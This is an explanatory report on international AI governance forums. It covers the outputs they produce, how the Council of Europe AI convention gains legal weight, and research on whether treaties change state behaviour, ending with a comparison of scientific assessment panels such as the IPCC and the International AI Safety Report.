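# What international AI forums can produce: standards, recommendations, capacity programmes and monitoring

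## International AI forums and the kinds of output they produce

An international AI forum is a standing or recurring body where several governments discuss or decide on artificial intelligence, with or without companies and other participants. Some are older organisations that added AI to their work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich states, agreed principles on AI in 2019. Others exist only for AI, such as the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations opened in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly six weeks of that summer. In that period, the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies met the heads of AI companies, the UN held its Dialogue,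 and the UN's telecommunications agency ran a separate summit in Geneva. China also hosted a conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed the agreement for another organisation.

An output is something a forum produces that outlasts its meeting, such as a text, a standard, a programme, a report or a review.

### Legal weight, uptake, compliance and effectiveness

An output's legal weight, uptake, compliance and effectiveness are easy to confuse. Legal weight is the degree to which the output creates legally binding duties for states or companies. Uptake is the extent to which the states or companies it addresses put it into law, rules or practice. Compliance is behaviour that is consistent with the output, whatever the cause. Effectiveness includes only the change in behaviour or harm that the output itself caused.

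An international agreement's legal weight, uptake, compliance and effectiveness can differ widely. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, bound Canada to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Canada ratified it and passed an implementing act, so the treaty had legal weight and some uptake, but emissions stayed well above the 1990 level, and in 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw. Russia met its own binding target by a wide margin, but mainly because its industry had collapsed in the 1990s, so the treaty had very little effect on its emissions. By contrast, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has no legal power over anyone, yet nearly every country with large banks has written the Committee's capital standards into national rules.

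So "non-binding" does not mean "ignored", and a long list of signatures is not yet compliance.

### Seven families of output

Scientific assessments set out what experts know about AI and its risks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity, presented its first assessment in July 2026. Governments do not have to act on these assessments.

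Governments use declarations and recommendations to state shared aims or give policy advice. Most of these texts are soft law, meaning they are agreed internationally but are not legally binding. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian in June 2026, including one on the safety of children online.

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements or test methods, used by engineers, auditors and purchasing departments rather than diplomats. It is usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. Company commitments are promises by AI developers. The forum gives them an occasion to make these promises and sometimes a form for reporting on them, as the G7 does through its Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Political backing for this kind of output can fade quickly. Tanner and colleagues note that the process got an updated reporting framework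 in May 2026, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it.

Alert and incident systems report when something has gone wrong, and their value depends mostly on how quickly they do so. Capacity programmes help countries get the skills, institutions, money, data or computing power they need to use and govern AI.

The last kind of output is the monitoring of states, in which other governments or a forum's staff check what a country has done. It ranges from peer review, where states assess one another under an agreed procedure, to audits with penalties. Much of what looks like monitoring in AI is research. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a team led from Beijing and Cambridge used 22 indicators and public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.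 The team found most of the countries weaker on evaluation and verification than on institutions. It said it was not judging or ranking them, and no government is required to respond to the findings.

### How researchers have sorted the proposals

Most of the literature sorts institutions by function instead of by output. Stix (2021) sketched an early blueprint for AI institutions at national and international level. The usual starting point today is Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies. They count as an institution anything from a formal organisation with a founding document to a loose group like the G7, and they distinguish seven models:

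- building a scientific consensus
- building political agreement and setting norms
- coordinating national policies and rules
- enforcing standards or bans
- keeping things stable and responding to emergencies
- doing research jointly across borders
- distributing the benefits of AI, or access to it

These seven match the seven families of output only loosely. Scientific consensus-building yields assessments, and the distribution of benefits is close to capacity programmes, but policy coordination might yield standards, peer review or the certification of whole countries. Joint research has no matching family because none of the main AI forums runs a shared laboratory. Company commitments have no corresponding model in the review, which covers bodies that states create. More fundamentally, a function is what somebody hopes a body will do, and a body with an enforcement function on paper may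 still produce only communiqués.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) groups the functions such institutions could perform into four models: one to establish scientific positions, one to set and help implement standards, one to widen access to advanced AI and one to do safety research. Many later proposals borrow from nuclear governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear case. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would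 not work for AI.

Other work dropped the idea of a single new agency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecast a "regime complex", several overlapping institutions with none in charge. That forecast has held up well. In 2025, Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred institutions and found that they had no hierarchy, were concentrated in Europe and differed only weakly in function, according to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). If existing bodies hardly differ in function, function is a poor guide to what any one of them will deliver, and it makes more sense to look at their outputs and the mechanisms that produce them.

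### The main forums at the end of 2026

The budget column gives the source of each forum's money, since that says more about its independence than the amount does.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Secretariat | Budget | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All 193 UN members; 40 experts | Co-chairs' summary, no vote | UN Secretariat | Existing UN resources, voluntary gifts | Annual scientific report, summary of talks |
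| AI summits | Those the host invites | Each participant signs or declines | Host government | Host government | Declarations, company pledges |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Consensus | Yearly presidency | Presidency | Leaders' declarations, code of conduct |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Yearly presidency | Presidency | Communiqués, principles |
| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income states | Consensus | Permanent, Paris | Members' dues, grants | Recommendations, policy data |
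| UNESCO | Nearly all states | Majority vote, usually consensus | Permanent, Paris | Members' dues, grants | Ethics recommendation, readiness assessments |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join its AI treaty | Two-thirds vote, usually consensus | Permanent, Strasbourg | Members' dues | Treaties |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Ballot of national bodies | Permanent, Geneva | Fees, sales of standards | Technical standards |
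| ITU | States, with companies as sector members | Usually consensus | Permanent, Geneva | Dues from states and companies | Technical standards, yearly AI summit |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes of about ten governments | Agreement among institutes | No permanent staff | Each institute's own | Joint tests, shared methods |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Undefined as of June 2026 | Shanghai | Undefined as of June 2026 | Development and capacity-building (planned) |
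| US–China dialogue | Two states | Both must agree | None announced | None announced | Talks, incident channel |

UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. ISO and IEC are major international standards organisations that work on AI through a joint committee. The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models.

The Dialogue is open to all UN members, but not all of them attended. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva.

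Guey and colleagues coded fifteen bodies and texts by their entry rules. The Western-led ones mostly admit states that share certain values, and they concentrate on rights and safety. The UN bodies are open to all and are based on human rights. The World AI Cooperation Organization, China's project, combines open entry with a development agenda, which no established body did. Some of this contrast comes from the method. The study's index adds up the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety, and the researchers chose cases to represent each bloc, so the placement of any one body is more useful than the overall picture of two poles.

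### What limits a forum's output

A forum's mandate sets the subject of its output and often the form. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, limits both to non-military AI. The Panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and produces a summary drafted by its two co-chairs.

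Suppose a Panel member becomes convinced that governments should license frontier models. No one in the process that follows has the power to require a licence. The Panel can report the evidence but cannot prescribe licensing. A delegate can raise the idea in Geneva, where it may be mentioned in the co-chairs' summary. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, then consult governments on "common understandings", which feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. That review takes place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and Dialogue continue.

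A narrow mandate has advantages, however. The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. A technical mandate can also keep rival countries cooperating. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to do so on ethical ones.

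When a forum decides by consensus, any member can hold out until the others drop a passage it dislikes, so the final text contains only what the least willing member will accept. Adding members can weaken the text but never strengthen it. Maas and Villalobos report this "lowest-common-denominator" problem as a standing criticism of broad forums. Majority voting removes the veto, but outvoted states still control their own laws and companies, so their resistance shifts from drafting to implementation.

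Summits mostly avoid both rules by letting each participant sign or stay away. The Paris text of November 2026, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), worked the same way, so nobody could block it. The leaders of only six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed it, along with ten companies and four other organisations, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

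In a two-party forum, each side has a veto, and the two can disagree even about terms. When the United States and China announced their dialogue in September 2026, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Apart from the name, both versions commit the two sides to much the same exchange of views on risks and benefits and channel for incidents.

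Larger forums therefore tend to work more slowly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares possible groups for writing safety standards, from the signatories of the 2024 Seoul summit declaration to a globally inclusive committee. It rates the Seoul group high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with consensus taking longer to reach among more members.

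A forum needs staff and money to do work that takes years. A few diplomats can draft a declaration in weeks, but reviewing the laws of fifty countries or training their regulators requires paid staff. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", and invited states, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions, which must be public. By contrast, after the June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, the State Department offered funding for three projects of between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a shipment-tracking pilot at Panama's ports. The member that provided the money also chose the project. Even so, participants in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the sums small for the ambition.

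Guey and colleagues use a rough checklist that gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The OECD principles and the Council of Europe's AI treaty score 4, the UN pair 3, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits 2. The World AI Cooperation Organization scores 1, but it was scored before the July signing. A budget of any size earns the point. The G7's Hiroshima process scores 3, the same as the UN pair, so the score does not measure strength.

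The remaining limit is whether the states and companies that build frontier models take part. According to the UN Panel, the United States has about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A forum without either government can still write standards, train officials and influence its own members' markets, but it cannot place legal duties on most frontier developers or inspect their laboratories without an invitation. Participation also varies in degree. The United States took part in Geneva, but at working level, with a White House adviser speaking for it.

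Companies can fill part of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed the Paris text although their own government did not. They know things about their models that no ministry knows, and they can change their practices without waiting for legislation. But a company's signature carries no public authority, and taking part in a forum does not give a company a vote. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that even in forums that welcome companies and civil society, states keep the decisive say over how soft law is put on the agenda, negotiated and implemented.

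Who decides also affects which kind of output a forum favours. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity programmes therefore start with an advantage in forums where governments draft the text, and that advantage has little to do with what companies, researchers or civil society groups consider most urgent.

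## How an output gains legal weight, and whether that changes behaviour

Governments that agree on a text also decide how firmly it will bind them. They have more than two options, although lawyers often sort the results into "hard" and "soft" law. The options differ in who has to act, by when, and what happens to a state that does nothing.

### Degrees of obligation

A ratified treaty is the most binding kind of output. A state ratifies a treaty by formally accepting it after signing, and many constitutions require parliament's approval first. The state is then legally bound to the other parties to carry out the treaty, and cannot use its own laws as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that has signed but not ratified need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Both duties fall on states, so a treaty normally affects a company only through the law its government passes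 to carry it out.

The next category is rules that a treaty body adopts and that bind every member unless it objects in time. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations work this way. Its members adopted amendments in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not objected. The amendments do not bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025. Aviation has a similar opt-out. Because silence counts as consent, a state that neglects to respond is bound, whereas under an ordinary treaty it would not be. None of the main AI forums can make rules about AI in this way.

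Some recommendations require states to consider them or report on them, but not to follow them. When the International Labour Organization adopts a recommendation on working conditions, each member government has to put it before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, and later report on its law and practice if the organisation asks. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also comes with a reporting duty. A government can meet such a duty without changing anything, although its officials do have to read the text and write a response.

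Governments that sign a political declaration make promises to one another without accepting a legal duty. A document's title does not determine whether it is a declaration or a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting of foreign ministers were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude one. Drafters who want a document to be non-binding therefore avoid "shall" and "agree", and write "intend", "affirm" or "resolve".

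With a voluntary standard, no government promises anything. A standards body publishes the document, and companies follow it or don't.

Clauses in a single text can carry different degrees of legal weight. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change obliges each party to set an emissions target and pursue domestic measures towards it, but does not legally require the party to meet the target. So it is often more useful to ask what a particular clause requires than whether the whole document is binding.

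### Obligation, precision and delegation

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far the text legally binds its parties. Precision is how clearly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is how far the parties have authorised a court, secretariat or other third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. Abbott and Snidal call law soft once governments weaken any of the three. This is broader than the ordinary sense of the term, because it treats a binding treaty with vague duties and no court as partly soft.

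Abbott and Snidal think governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. It is easier to negotiate, limits their sovereignty less and leaves room to learn when nobody knows how a problem will develop. Hard law makes promises more credible and gives the parties a third party to turn to when they disagree about what they promised.

Obligation, precision and outside checking can also vary independently. Many technical standards are not binding, but their clauses are precise and an outside certifier checks compliance. The first AI treaty is binding, but its clauses are fairly loose and it has little outside checking.

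### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which it calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention decided early on to keep it general. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to a feasibility study of December 2020. An ordinary convention would have contained concrete duties and given rights to individuals. A framework convention, which the Council rarely uses, sets out broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion in applying them. The study listed three reasons to prefer a framework convention: detailed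 duties might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

The negotiators weakened the text further. According to Stoyanova, the first public draft, from June 2022, applied to both public and private actors. It also gave people the right to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with a machine. A new draft in July 2023 dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of the individual rights. In the final version, states need only "seek to ensure", "as appropriate", that people know they are interacting with an AI system.

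Outsiders can document what the negotiators removed but not which governments insisted on removing it, because the drafting group met in confidence and the Council has kept states' positions secret, as it normally does with treaties. Civil society groups complained that involving non-members such as the United States had weakened the safeguards and shut them out of the drafting.

#### Scope and private companies

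The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) covers activities throughout the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must apply the whole treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. If a city hires a firm to run an algorithm that allocates housing, the state is as responsible for the algorithm as if the city had run it.

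For all other private activity, which includes nearly everything AI developers do, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which accompanies the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it, allows for voluntary measures and does not necessarily require new legislation. A government could therefore argue that a code of conduct for its AI companies is enough.

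PACE, the Council's own parliamentary assembly, had always held that private actors should fall within the treaty's scope. It nevertheless welcomed the final draft.

The convention has three large exemptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption matters a good deal for frontier AI because most of the treaty does not apply while a company is still training a model or testing it in a closed environment, even in a country that has ratified it.

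Within that scope, parties must have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and must make remedies available to people whose rights an AI system has violated. They also need a framework for managing risk, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

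#### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The convention must first be ratified by five signatories, at least three of them member states of the Council. Three months must then pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. For instance, if the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is still some way from entering into force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The signatories are 15 of the Council's 46 member states, the European Union, and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. The most recent signatory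 is Albania, which signed in June 2026.

The only ratification came from the European Union, on 15 May 2026, at a Council of Europe meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Union counts towards the five required ratifications but is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. No EU country is listed in its own name, but under EU law an agreement that the Union concludes also binds its 27 members.

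Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies, and the others can wait until they ratify. Norway and the EU will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, the EU through its 2024 AI Act, while Ukraine will take other measures.

#### The follow-up body

After the treaty enters into force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, propose amendments and help to settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the Conference will set. Each party must also have at least one independent domestic body with the powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance.

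At least in form, the convention rates fairly high on obligation, one of Abbott and Snidal's dimensions. Most articles begin with "each Party shall", and the convention permits only one reservation, which lets federal states limit the obligations they take on for their constituent states or provinces. But some of the wording is softer, such as "seek to ensure" and "is called upon", and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

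The duties are imprecise. A typical one is to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some goal, with no threshold, deadline or test method. Because "maintain" is enough, a state whose laws already serve the goal may not need to change anything.

Delegation is also low, since there is no court and the Conference cannot impose an interpretation. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Stoyanova argues that abstract wording need not weaken obligations, because existing human rights law can fill in the content. That is plausible where courts have already worked out the relevant rights, but they have barely started to do so for the risks of frontier models.

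### How voluntary texts become binding

Ratification is slow, and much of what AI forums produce was never open to it. A voluntary text can still acquire binding force later, by one of several routes:

- **Domestic law:** a legislature copies the text into a statute or refers to it there, as several have done with safety practices that AI companies first pledged voluntarily.
- **Trade law:** world trade rules tell governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.
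- **Contracts:** a customer writes the standard into a purchase agreement and can sue a supplier who ignores it.
- **Procurement:** a government buys only from companies that meet the standard.
- **Loan conditions:** a lender such as the World Bank releases money only after the borrower has adopted the text.
- **Court use:** a judge consults the text to decide what a vaguer duty, such as reasonable care, requires.

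On most of these routes, the people who make the text binding did not help negotiate it. A procurement office, for example, can give a standard more force in one market than a summit of heads of government could, and it does not need consensus to do so.

Courts can also extend a treaty's influence beyond what its parties agreed. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's tobacco packaging rules before an arbitration tribunal, which ruled for Uruguay in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the World Health Organization's tobacco convention as having had "paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence. The AI convention might have a similar influence even if few countries ratify it. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. In a 2008 case on trade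 unions, it relied partly on treaty provisions that Turkey, the defendant, had not accepted. Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to guide the development of human rights standards.

Parties can also make a framework convention more specific over time by adding protocols. The parties to the tobacco convention adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, but it did not enter into force until 2018. An AI protocol on a similar schedule would apply to very different systems from those its drafters had in mind. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* lists delay among the main drawbacks of treaties, along with the risk that negotiations fail or produce something unworkable.

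### Do treaties change what states do?

Giving an output legal weight is worth the effort only if binding force affects behaviour. The best-known optimistic account, *On Compliance* (1993) by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states mostly keep their treaties because they helped negotiate the terms and would not have consented to something that ran badly against their interests. Ministries then follow the agreed rule because weighing the pros and cons afresh each time takes a lot of work, and because officials feel some obligation to keep promises.

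When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous treaty text, a lack of money or skills, or domestic change that takes longer than the treaty allows, rather than deliberate cheating. If they are right, sanctions mostly don't address the problem, and clearer rules, openness about performance and technical help are better remedies.

This diagnosis fits parts of AI governance well. The convention requires an expert, well-funded oversight body, which a rich state can easily provide but a small one would struggle to. The World Internet Conference also found that most countries are weak in evaluation and verification, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity.

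George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is high but thought this was little evidence that treaties change behaviour, because states tend to sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that deep agreements need penalties to match the temptation to cheat, whereas shallow ones get high compliance without enforcement.

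A purely self-interested state complies only if its gain from cheating is no greater than the chance that others detect it multiplied by the loss they then impose. Suppose an AI agreement requires safety reports that cost a country's developers $10 million. With a one-in-two chance of detection, a penalty of $20 million is enough. If the agreement instead delays the release of a frontier model at a cost of $2 billion, the penalty has to be at least $4 billion. The success of an agreement on reports would therefore be little evidence that an agreement on delays would succeed.

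#### A worked example of selection

Suppose the world has 100 states, 40 of them join an agreement, and 36 of those comply, for a compliance rate of 90%. But 34 of the 36 were already doing what the agreement requires before it existed. The table adds an invented figure for the 60 states that stayed out.

| | States | Behaved as required before | Behave as required now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 34 (85%) | 36 (90%) |
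| Non-members | 60 | 18 (30%) | 18 (30%) |

The last column shows a gap of 60 percentage points between members and outsiders, but 55 of those points existed before the agreement, which changed the behaviour of two states. A researcher who looks only at that column might credit the agreement with the whole gap.

Two is a somewhat better result than it sounds, because it is a third of the six members that had anything to change. The before-and-after comparison can also miss some effects. If three of the 34 members that already followed the practice would have abandoned it without the agreement, the agreement is responsible for the behaviour of five states, not two. The agreement may also influence non-members. Suppose six of them follow its example, which raises their rate from 30% to 40%, while the members' rate rises by only 5 points. A standard study, which subtracts the non-members' change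 from the members', would conclude that joining lowered the rate by 5 points, although the agreement had improved behaviour in eight states.

The selection problem is real, but it does not settle the matter in favour of Downs and his co-authors. Jana von Stein studied a commitment in the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty to leave certain foreign payments unrestricted, and argued that it mainly screened states, attracting those already inclined to keep payments free. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) dispute her statistical method, including its strong distributional assumptions. They grant that selection bias is a serious problem, but answer that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. In the worked example, 34 states are evidence of screening and two of constraint.

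The AI convention's only ratification so far looks like screening. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposed decision to conclude the convention, including a clause on the exclusive means of implementing it. Stoyanova quotes the equivalent clause from the decision to sign, under which the Union will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU therefore ratified a treaty that it planned to meet with existing legislation. The entry rules probably add to the effect, since Guey and colleagues class the convention among the instruments that select members by shared values. The ratification still has value, because the treaty would be one more obstacle if a future European Parliament wanted to gut the AI Act, but that benefit would show up only if Parliament tried.

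### The 2022 meta-analysis

Individual cases can support either side, so it helps to look across many treaties. Steven Hoffman and colleagues did this in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022), using methods from medicine, where researchers pool many trials of the same drug to estimate its average effect.

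Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders describes a ten-year project that searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* reports that only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave results in enough detail to be combined. The team put the estimates on a common scale and averaged them by policy field. Its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists the comparisons planned in advance, which were by policy field, enforcement, number of states involved and quality of study design. This makes it less likely that the team chose comparisons after seeing which results looked striking.

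Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary of its own study, reports measurable progress towards the treaties' aims in only one of six policy fields, trade and finance. It reports none for environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime or security treaties.

The researchers also compared four features that negotiators can choose: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement had the potential to make treaties more effective. As Poirier and Hoffman explain in a policy brief, they tested these features only on treaties outside trade and finance, so the result does not simply reflect the success of trade agreements.

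Global Strategy Lab concludes that future treaties in other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement, and may cause unintended harm. The AI convention, which is essentially a human rights treaty, does badly by that standard because it has no sanctions. It does have reporting and oversight, but the study found that these mechanisms made no difference.

#### Objections

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The 53 treaties are a tiny sample of the more than 250,000 that exist, and an unusual one, because researchers tend to study treaties whose effects are in doubt. Many other treaties cover matters like extradition, air routes or double taxation, where states routinely comply and few scholars measure the effect.

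Treaties that nearly every country joins are also hard to evaluate this way, because they leave no comparison group. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, most of them within a few years. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* tried to address this with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries chosen to match the ratifying country's earlier record and show what would have happened without ratification. As far as its researchers knew, it was only the second quantitative analysis of the effects of adopting that convention. In the first, Simmons had found weakly significant benefits for measles vaccination and no significant effect on vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The researchers also note that results for human rights treaties have varied with the treaty and the method. A poor average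 across these treaties is therefore weak evidence about any one of them.

Averaging across fields is also difficult because some effects are easier to measure than others. A tariff cut takes effect on a known date and appears in customs data, whereas respect for human rights changes slowly and governments hide abuses. Better monitoring can make a country's record look worse by revealing more abuses. Some of the gap between trade and the other fields may therefore be due to differences in measurement.

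The enforcement result has its own selection problem. States accept penalties more readily where they already expect to comply, so a treaty with sanctions may do well because of who signed it and why. The result supports the view of Downs and his co-authors that enforcement matters, but their own argument about selection is a reason to be careful with it.

Still, measurement probably doesn't explain everything, because trade agreements have a structural advantage in that their benefits are easy to withhold from a single country. If one government raises its tariffs, a partner can raise tariffs on that country alone. A government that tried to punish another's carbon emissions by emitting more itself would hurt every other country too. Human rights treaties are even harder to enforce, since the victims live in the violating state and other governments lose little by ignoring the violations.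 Global Strategy Lab itself says the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve. The result is best read as a warning that ratification alone often achieves little, and as moderately good evidence that penalties help.

The findings also do not show that non-binding texts do better, because the study compared treaties with the absence of treaties, not with soft law. A comparable evaluation exists for the World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, which discourages rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* surveyed informants in four high-income countries four years after the code's adoption. Most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, and an earlier round at eleven months had produced almost the same result. The researchers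 looked for explanations in governments' incentives to act, the presence of anyone able to promote compliance or penalise departures, and the presence of well-resourced groups pushing for implementation, all of which a treaty can also lack.

AI agreements could most directly copy the advantage of trade agreements by tying compliance to something that states want and others can withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using access to advanced chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier models, and countries without a certificate could not import the chips. Because very few companies can make them, exclusion would be a serious penalty. But it would mostly affect countries that depend on imports and do little to restrain the states that control the supply.

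Those states would have to accept limits, and the nuclear precedent suggests that good drafting alone won't bring that about. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They consider a similar bargain on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability between them would look like.

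## Shared scientific assessments of AI risk

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will find it hard to agree on limits, so several forums have started by commissioning a shared account of the evidence. The experts who write such an assessment collect existing research, judge how strong it is, and record where specialists agree, where they differ and what nobody knows yet. The assessment has no legal weight, but a delegate who rejects a finding shared by experts from dozens of countries will have to give a reason.

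### Three ways to write an assessment

The best-known model for these assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Like the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Scientific Panel on AI summarise published research, but they give governments much less control over the text.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
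|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | Member governments, which also approve the outline | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the authors | An elected bureau of scientists, from nominations | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who comments on drafts | Outside experts and governments | Outside experts and government nominees | Mostly the members themselves |
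| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |
| Who receives it | Climate negotiators | AI summits | The UN Global Dialogue |

An IPCC report goes through several drafts. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then approved its Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors attend these sessions and can refuse wording that their chapters do not support, so delegates can cut or soften findings but not add unsupported ones. In 2014, for example, delegates reviewing another volume's summary removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but the charts stayed in the longer technical summary.

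Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the British government provides its staff. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. These nominees could comment, but Bengio and the other experts had full discretion over the content.

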